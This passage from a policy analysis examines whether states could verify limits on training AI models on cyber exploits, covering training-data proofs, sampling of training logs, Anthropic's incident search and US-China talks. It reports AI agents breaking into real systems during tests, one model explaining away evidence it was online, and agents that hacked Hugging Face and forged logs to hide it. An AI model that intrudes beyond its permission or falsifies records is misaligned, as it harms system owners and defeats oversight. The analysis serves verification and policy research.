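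Undeclared data is harder to catch than a false checkpoint. The memorisation test can't find it because the inspector doesn't know which documents to test. Repeating a stretch of training exposed the extra data when the researchers added 5% from a different source, but they acknowledge that their method can miss small additions. Exploit data could easily be that small. Xiaomi trained its 9-billion-parameter model on 11 billion tokens of cybersecurity data, which would be less than 0.04% of the 30 trillion tokens used to pretrain the larger MiMo.

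The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces the data by attempting tasks during the run, so the developer can't fix the order of the data in advance. As it stands, proof of training data could help check for large exploit datasets in pretraining, but it couldn't verify compliance with a ban on rewarding successful attacks.

Inspectors might check the training environments instead of the model's attempts at them. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could account for synthetic data by handing over the program that generated it. For reinforcement learning, that would mean handing over the environments and their graders, and inspectors could look for graders that reward a break-in. They could also rerun some attempts from saved checkpoints. A developer has far fewer environments than attempts, so this would be less work than reading the attempts,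 but inspectors would still have to know that the list of environments was complete.

Letting foreign inspectors read these records would expose a developer's most valuable secrets. Records of successful hacking practice also contain working exploits, so the inspectors would receive some of the material that the agreement was meant to limit.

Shavit and Baker's group both propose checking a developer's records without revealing them by using a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides have examined and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer loads its records, an agreed program checks them, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out. That would protect the secrets in the records, but the two governments would first have to agree on a program that recognises prohibited training. To write it, they would have to settle the same questions that make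 the treaty hard to draft, such as when a debugging task counts as an exploit.

### Layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. They argue that each could verify compliance on its own if states built it in full, and that several together would make up for one another's weak points. Three are technical: security features built into chips, taps on the network connections between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each of the six would have to answer four questions:

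- Did the developer describe its declared training accurately?
- Did that training follow the rules?
- Did its known data centres do anything else?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre?

A developer that wanted to cheat would do so where inspection was weakest, so verification is about as strong as its weakest part. For exploit training, the weakest part is probably checking whether the training follows the rules. A state could account for every chip and still not know whether a task rewarded the model for repairing a program or for breaking into it.

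Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but warn that states will probably be able to get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Their proposals cover only work that takes thousands of chips and several months. For example, a state could confirm that 90% of a frontier model's training data follows a rule, but it might not be able to confirm that 100% does, because someone could break the rule with very little computing.

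To verify a ban on exploit training, inspectors would need to check nearly all of a developer's training tasks. If they had checked 90% of MiMo's reinforcement-learning tasks and found none that involved cybersecurity, all of its cybersecurity tasks could still have been in the remaining 10%.

Work from 2026 has mostly improved the accounting for chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record a cluster's network traffic in a form both sides could trust. This could make it harder to omit activity from the logs, but the proposal doesn't cover how to decide whether the declared work complies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) analyses ways to enforce agreements through specialised AI chips, but leaves out consumer graphics cards, which PrivEsc-LLM runs on.

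### How many records would inspectors have to read?

Suppose inspectors do get access to a complete log of a model's training attempts. If a fraction f of the records is offensive and the inspectors read n records chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one offensive record is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − f)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), which is close to 3/f when f is small.

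| Offensive share of the log | Random samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 4%, the share of cybersecurity tasks in MiMo's reinforcement learning | 74 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |

Sampling would work very well against a developer that trained on hacking tasks as heavily as Xiaomi did and kept honest logs. Reading 74 attempts would take an expert a few days at most. Even 300,000 records are manageable if another model screens them first.

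The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every offensive record. If they recognise only half, the share they can detect falls from f to f/2 and they need twice as many samples, or about 600,000 when f is 1 in 100,000. False alarms may cause more trouble, because under a treaty each one could become an accusation against another state. If inspectors wrongly flag one harmless record in 1,000, a sample of 300,000 produces about 300 false alarms and only 3 real finds.

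Missing records are worse. If the offensive attempts aren't in the log, f is 0, and so is the chance of finding one at any sample size.

### What happened when Anthropic searched its own records

A search Anthropic ran in 2026 shows how large such records are and how hard it is to know where to look. The company was looking for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests of its hacking skill, and on July 30 it disclosed three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

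Anthropic had found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from its cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The scan relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August, while collecting records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January.

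Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from reinforcement learning and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Random sampling would have been a poor way to find the four incidents, which took place in seven test runs. If each run counts as one transcript, inspectors would have had to read about 167 million transcripts, a third of the total, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the seven. (The formula above gives a higher number because it allows for reading the same transcript twice, which matters in a sample this large.) Anthropic could search instead of sampling because it knew what internet access looks like in a transcript. Exploit training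 also has some recognisable signs, such as a request to capture a flag, but a debugging task that happens to reward an exploit may have none.

The wider search is good evidence that a developer can examine hundreds of millions of records within weeks, so volume alone doesn't make inspection impossible. But the first search left out transcripts that mattered, even though Anthropic knew its own systems and had strong reasons to find the incidents before someone else did. A foreign inspector could also miss records, because they would know much less about the systems and would depend on the developer to say where the records were.

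Logs can also be incomplete by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that stopped Anthropic's safety filters from blocking requests made through its human feedback platforms. It also switched off the record of flagged requests, and this lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The raw transcripts still existed, but an inspector who relied on that record would have found nothing wrong.

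Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests how much access a serious investigation requires. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. Anthropic chose to work with METR, and would be far less likely to accept these terms from a rival government.

### Purchases and insiders

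If states licensed the companies that sell practice environments, the companies' sales records would show who had bought what. Several of the known sellers are American, so the US government could learn something about purchases by Chinese laboratories, but the Chinese government would learn about purchases by American laboratories only if the US government told it. Purchases are also weak evidence about training, because a customer may use an environment only for testing, and a developer that builds its own doesn't need to buy one.

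Insiders could reveal more than any sensor because they know what the training was for. Employees have to choose the targets, write the graders and read traces for signs of cheating. One of them could tell an inspector that a set of logs was missing, which sampling can't reveal.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple and nearly ready for use, with precedents in other fields. How well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. In a large company, so many people would probably know about a violation that management couldn't count on all of them to stay silent. A project with a handful of carefully chosen staff is less likely to be exposed, and staff in a state that punishes disclosure have a strong reason to say nothing.

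A state can gather its own intelligence without the other side's permission, which makes this the most realistic source if relations are bad. But other states can't easily check what an intelligence service reports, and the service may withhold good evidence to protect the person who supplied it. The intelligence may therefore convince one government that another is cheating without convincing anyone else.

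### What a finished model can reveal

Testing a finished model requires much less access than reading its training records. Anyone can download an open-weight model and try it on hacking tasks. Models available only through a company's service are harder to test because safeguards may block the attempt. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might recognise a test and change the model's answers, and that tests of public products miss models used only in private.

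But a rule on training concerns how a model learned, which a test of its abilities doesn't directly measure. One possible clue that a model was trained on exploits is that it is unusually good at developing them but no better than other models at finding flaws. Claude Mythos 5 fits this pattern when compared with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says it did not deliberately train on cybersecurity tasks.

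The clue is unreliable because general progress also makes models better at writing exploits. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.8 turned about 13% of its promising starts into full exploits, and Opus 5 reached 60% eight weeks later, although neither had cyber-focused training. If inspectors had looked at Opus 4.8 in May and decided to treat anything above 50% as suspicious, by July they would have accused Anthropic of training that it says it did not do.

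The research group Epoch AI has found that AI progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautions that the acceleration may be confined to tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Exploit development is similar to both, so a model could get much better at it through permitted training on ordinary code, even if it improved much less at other things.

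A model's abilities can also be misleading evidence of how it was trained. Xiaomi is the large developer with the best-documented cyber training, yet its model MiMo was far better at reproducing known flaws than at developing exploits. A test for exceptional exploit development would not have flagged MiMo, because Xiaomi had trained it on crashes.

Inspectors could improve the test by comparing each model with others of similar general ability, but they would need to know which of those models had no cyber training, and usually only the developers know that. Even a fairly good test would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose it flagged 80% of models with cyber training and 30% of those without, and half of all models had such training. A flagged model would then have had the training with a probability of:

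0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 73%

That would be a reasonable basis for asking to see the developer's records but a poor one for sanctions, since more than a quarter of the accused developers would be innocent.

Even developers have trouble tracing a model's behaviour back to its training. After the four incidents, Anthropic examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series to learn why Mythos 5 had explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. The company found no single cause, despite its full access. Hacking skill may be easier to trace than a habit of reasoning, but an outsider with only the finished model has much less evidence.

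### Small projects and state programmes

None of these technical schemes can reliably detect training runs below a certain size. Shavit accepts this limit because using hardware to enforce rules on small runs would mean monitoring people's personal computers, which would be ethically unacceptable. The limit may not matter much for large general models, but it matters more for hacking because a small model can become good at a narrow kind of attack with little computing power.

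Secret state programmes are a different problem, because the government that signs the agreement is also the one that might break it. Inspectors check what a state declares, then look for chips and data centres it left out. An intelligence service that trained a model on its own unpublished exploits would have a strong reason to refuse inspectors entry, since the training records would show which systems it could break into. States could openly exempt such programmes, but the agreement would then not bind some of the most capable attackers.

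### Which of the draft rules could states check?

Violations would be much easier to see under some of the five draft rules in the previous section than under others. A ban on publishing exploits would be the easiest to check, because anyone can see what is published online, but it would also harm defenders the most.

A seller's home state could check compliance with a seller licence by reading the company's accounts, but other states would have to trust its findings. Under a facility rule, inspectors could visit the approved sites and examine their network connections, but they would find it much harder to show that no such training took place elsewhere.

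The ban on rewarding successful attacks would be the hardest to verify. A developer could use the same target, model and chips legally with a grader that rewards crashing the program, but illegally with one that rewards taking control of it. The two graders might differ by only a few lines of code, so inspectors would need to see the graders and confirm that the developer had used them.

A duty to declare has the same weakness if a developer leaves something out, but it gives inspectors a specific statement to compare with logs, staff interviews and test results. The draft rule requires a developer to report once it passes 100,000 training attempts at finding or exploiting flaws. In a complete log as large as the one Anthropic searched, 100,000 attempts would be about 1 record in 4,800, and inspectors would need to sample around 14,400 records for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt.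 One such record wouldn't prove that the developer had passed the threshold, but it would contradict a declaration of no such training.

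## Are states negotiating anything of this kind, and would it hold?

No government is known to be negotiating limits on exploit datasets or cyber-specific training. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. According to the American side, they also agree that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. None of this restricts what developers train on. A binding ban would probably not hold now, because the states with the strongest hacking programmes would give up the most and could cheat with little risk of exposure. An exchange of declarations about such training is more realistic.

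### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The main agreement dates from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two commitments, with the next round of talks due in November.

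Neither the US nor China has publicly defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which events would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other. The channel could plausibly be used to report an attack that nobody ordered. Anthropic's models, for example, broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skill. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters report, describes a larger case from July, in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide it by forging logs. If agents like these got into a Chinese power company, a quick warning might keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an American attack, though the developer could carry on training the same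 way afterwards.

In the same Reuters report, an anonymous source said Washington had floated asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. This is the American idea closest to a rule for developers, but it isn't among the AI commitments that the two governments announced three weeks later. Even if the laboratories accepted it, they could share signs of an attack, such as the addresses it came from, without revealing anything about how they train their models.

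Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the United States, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the commitment, one covering "any military decisions" and the other covering only "major military actions".

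The official Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and says AI must always remain under human control, but the article doesn't mention military decisions. Governments often leave things out of such accounts, so Bessent may be right about what the presidents said. But without a published text, outsiders can't tell what they agreed. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Even a more detailed agreement would govern how armed forces use AI, not how developers train it, and would leave out most espionage and all ordinary crime.

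The planned talks on testing could come closer to the subject. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A cyber range built for testing can also be used for training, so a government that handed over its ranges would help its rival's developers. Both sides will probably prefer to share methods and results instead. No known public report mentions a separate November session on AI. The two presidents may take up the subject again in December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

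### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the September commitments as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate, so that an accident or misunderstanding is less likely to escalate. Lonergan doesn't count the commitments as arms control because they don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they include no verification or enforcement.

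This is also why the two governments could agree so quickly. A state can set up a hotline with a rival it distrusts because it loses little even if the rival never calls. But it gives up a real advantage if it stops training models on exploits, so it needs to know that its rival has stopped too.

Even undemanding arrangements such as talks can lapse. The United States and China held their first AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* reports that the channel did not continue after the American administration changed. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the delegations were mismatched, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. A similar mismatch would be a serious obstacle to a rule on training,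 since the negotiators would have to discuss technical details such as what an automatic grader rewards.

An earlier cyber agreement between the United States and China gives some idea of how long a promise without verification might last. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The security company FireEye recorded far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups over the following months, but found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. By November 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The promise may have helped for a while. It was also easier to check than a promise about training would be, because a company that has been hacked can investigate, while training on a practice target leaves no victim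 to do so.

### Has anyone proposed limits on exploit training?

As of December 2026, no known treaty text or proposal from a government, institute or scholar would have states limit exploit datasets or offensive training environments by name. China's draft export catalogue lists technology for generating malicious code with AI, but it controls exports and does not cover domestic training. The closest international texts restrict hacking tools, the abilities of finished models, or AI development in general.

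A norm on malicious tools already has wide support. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on 11 voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. Under one of them, states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques. A government could argue that a packaged set of exploits for training is such a tool, but the norm doesn't define "malicious", and each state can decide for itself what its developers' collections are for.

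In Beijing in March 2024, a group of prominent Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Because this rule limits a model's abilities, inspectors could check it by testing the finished model, without reading its training records. But general training now provides much of this ability, so a developer could cross the line without training on any hacking tasks. Some current models may already have crossed it.

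The most detailed proposal for an agreement on AI development is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of AI smarter than humans. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips, and prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

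The research clause could cover a new method of reinforcement learning first tried on hacking. It probably wouldn't cover a known method applied to new hacking tasks, and it wouldn't make a collection of exploits illegal. The size limits would also miss small specialist models. The proposal prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring for clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The Vienna researchers trained their model, PrivEsc-LLM, on four such chips for about 13 hours. Even at full speed, the chips could have performed only about 2 × 10²⁰ operations in that time, one five-thousandth of the cap.

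For frontier models, the cap on general training might reduce hacking skill more than a rule on exploits would, because it would hold back the general coding and reasoning skill that Claude Opus 5 relied on to write exploits. But it would also hold back everything else a more capable model could do, so it would sacrifice a great deal to limit hacking.

### Would states keep such a promise?

Supporters of a treaty on cyber weapons reasonably argue that people give up on the idea too easily. States have negotiated limits on chemical and biological weapons even though the ingredients have civilian uses. A clear rule also helps when someone breaks it, because victims and their allies can point to an agreed standard instead of arguing about whether the behaviour was acceptable. On this view, agreeing on some clear limit matters more than exactly where it is set.

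Much of the case for a treaty depends on defence being stronger than attack. If a well-run network can withstand most attacks, a state that complies doesn't face disaster when a rival cheats, so it can accept imperfect verification. AI could strengthen defence by helping defenders find flaws first. For now, though, maintainers have patched only a small share of the flaws that AI has found in open-source software, and a state that cheats could use its model to exploit the rest.

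The case for a cyber treaty also mostly concerns attacks by one state on another. Concentrating on states made sense a few years ago, because few criminal groups could carry out a sophisticated attack on their own. That is less true when anyone can download a capable model. A treaty would have to bind developers as well as armed forces, and a private training run is much harder to detect than an attack on a power grid.

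Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that calls for an international agreement against using AI to create biological weapons are disconnected from reality. According to Lewis, an agreement would need a small number of participants who share a sense of danger and a belief that it requires action. Lewis thinks China worries about AI as a weapon but believes it can manage the risk without pausing development.

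The US position also fails the second condition. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The United States has also urged other G20 members to take a hands-off approach, and Bessent has called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that believes this has little reason to give up training that might extend its lead.

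Lewis's argument about dual use applies even more strongly to hacking. People who first tried to control biological weapons considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce a weapon. A brewery needs some conversion first, but a developer can use the same practice target, unchanged, to train a model that tests a customer's network or one that attacks a stranger's.

Mistaken accusations are a danger in both fields. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons. Inspectors who inferred secret cyber training from a model's test scores would also make mistakes, though these would be more likely to lead to sanctions than to a military strike.

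Biology is in some respects the easier case. Lewis points out that biological weapons are hard to use and may infect the attacker, so a state that renounces them gives up little of military value. Intelligence services can use hacking tools every day, aim them at one ministry or company, deny responsibility, and stop when they like. States could also add rules on AI to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, but no comparable treaty bans cyber weapons. Lewis's doubts about biology therefore apply, if anything, more strongly to cyber.

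### Why states would seek exemptions

By 2015 at least 29 governments had military or intelligence units dedicated to offensive hacking, according to a *Wall Street Journal* survey. These units would want to train models on their own secret exploits without showing them to foreign inspectors, so they would almost certainly ask for an exemption. The EU's AI Act sets a precedent by excluding AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

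An agreement with such an exemption could still be useful. Intelligence services usually keep their best tools to themselves, so a secret government model wouldn't immediately help people who extort hospitals. But secret tools can leak. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit the US National Security Agency had developed for Windows, and within weeks the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. A stolen model could do more damage than a stolen exploit, because patching one flaw wouldn't make the model useless.

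Without an exemption, some states would be tempted to sign and cheat. Suppose a secret training programme is worth G to a state, the other parties would detect it with probability p, and detection would cost the state C. Cheating doesn't pay if:

p × C > G

If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty for being caught has to be more than ten times the value of the programme to deter a violation. Sanctions that large are hard to threaten credibly against the United States or China. Better verification and more people inside the programme who might report it would both raise the chance of detection.

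The parties would also argue over where to set the limits. Lewis says that in past talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. Governments could propose similarly one-sided limits on exploit training. A ban on rewarding models for taking full control of browsers and phones might mainly affect American laboratories, whose models are the strongest at developing exploits. A ban that applied only to open-weight models would fall heavily on Chinese companies such as Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each government could cite safety to defend the version that suited it.

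China might ask for concessions on chips in return. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) cites reporting that Washington put AI-directed cyberattacks at the top of its list for the September summit, while Beijing wanted to reopen the export controls on advanced chips. The United States kept chips out of the talks in which it proposed an incident alert system, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trading chips for limits on exploit training would be a bad deal for the United States if its concern was hacking skill. More chips would let Chinese developers do more general training, which also improves hacking, and inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can check training tasks.

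### How long could a restriction delay others?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. So without an agreement, a hacking skill that appears in the best closed model becomes available to everyone about half a year later. The extra delay from a restriction would depend on who complies.

If the leading closed laboratories complied and one good open-weight developer didn't, the agreement would hardly delay open-weight models from reaching today's frontier, because that developer would keep its own training tasks. It might lose a little time if it depended on distillation (training on a stronger model's output), since closed models with less exploit training would provide fewer successful attacks to copy. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's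 Fable for its K3 model.

If every developer complied, general progress would have to replace the missing training. Anthropic's models give a rough idea of how long that might take. Opus 5.5 matched the specialist Mythos 5.1 after three weeks, while Opus 5 still trailed Mythos Preview at finishing exploits after three and a half months. Neither comparison is clean, because it is uncertain which of these models had cyber training. A guess of one to six months seems fair, and adding it to the existing lag gives:

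(6 to 7 months) + (1 to 6 months) = 7 to 13 months

Full compliance might delay the arrival of a given skill in open-weight models by one to six months. The delay could be longer, because cyber training seems to help weaker models most and the present lag already reflects such training at companies like Xiaomi. It could also be shorter, because once a developer publishes a strong general model, anyone outside the agreement can train it to hack. Doing this with a frontier-sized model would take much more computing power and harder targets than PrivEsc-LLM did, but the new developer would not have to repeat the general training.

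A delay of a few months would be useful if software makers spent it fixing the flaws they already know about. At the current pace, many would still be unfixed when the delay ended. A restriction would also have to cover new open-weight releases from the start, since a later agreement could not recall models that people had already downloaded.

The small number of leading developers makes an agreement a little easier. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiMo, the models used in much of the published work on training hacking agents, all come from Chinese companies, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover most of the important developers. That fits Lewis's advice to keep the number of participants small. The agreement would last only until a capable developer appeared in another country, and its limits on American and Chinese developers would give such a competitor an opportunity.

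### How much trust each arrangement needs

States could choose a binding ban, mutual declarations, a norm among laboratories, or domestic licensing. These options differ in whom each state has to trust and what it loses if that trust is misplaced.

| Arrangement | What a participant has to believe | Loss if others cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Binding ban | Rivals' training records are complete and their intelligence services comply | Falls behind in exploit development, perhaps without knowing it |
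| Mutual declarations | Rivals report most large training programmes honestly | Acts on false information but keeps its own training |
| Norm among laboratories | Competitors comply and their governments don't order otherwise | Loses customers until it abandons the norm |
| Domestic licensing | Its own regulators can supervise its own companies | Bears costs that foreign developers avoid |

The binding ban needs more trust than the two governments have shown. They have yet to publish a common text on military AI, a simpler subject. States could make a ban less risky by letting each party withdraw at short notice, but this would protect a party only if it found out that it had a reason to withdraw.

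A norm among laboratories could start sooner because it needs no treaty. Other developers could follow Anthropic's example with Opus 5 and state publicly whether they trained a model on security tasks. However, Xiaomi has published its security tasks for anyone to use, and the White House is accusing a Chinese laboratory of copying an American one. Companies in this position are unlikely to trust each other enough to give up a commercial advantage. American laboratories that agreed with each other to withhold a product feature might also face problems under competition law.

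Domestic licensing requires no trust in a rival, and both governments have used export controls on AI. Licensing would let a state learn which of its companies do offensive cyber training and how well they protect the results. But strict conditions would handicap a state's own developers while foreign ones carried on, so governments would probably keep the conditions light.

Mutual declarations best fit the existing talks. If the United States and China do exchange methods for testing models before release, each could also state whether a model had cyber-specific training, on roughly what scale, and how it scored on agreed tests. Neither would have to reveal its exploits or stop any training. A false declaration would mislead the other side but would not reduce that side's cyber capabilities, and a leak or defector could later expose the deception. Governments would still leave out their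 secret programmes, so the declarations would mostly describe commercial models.
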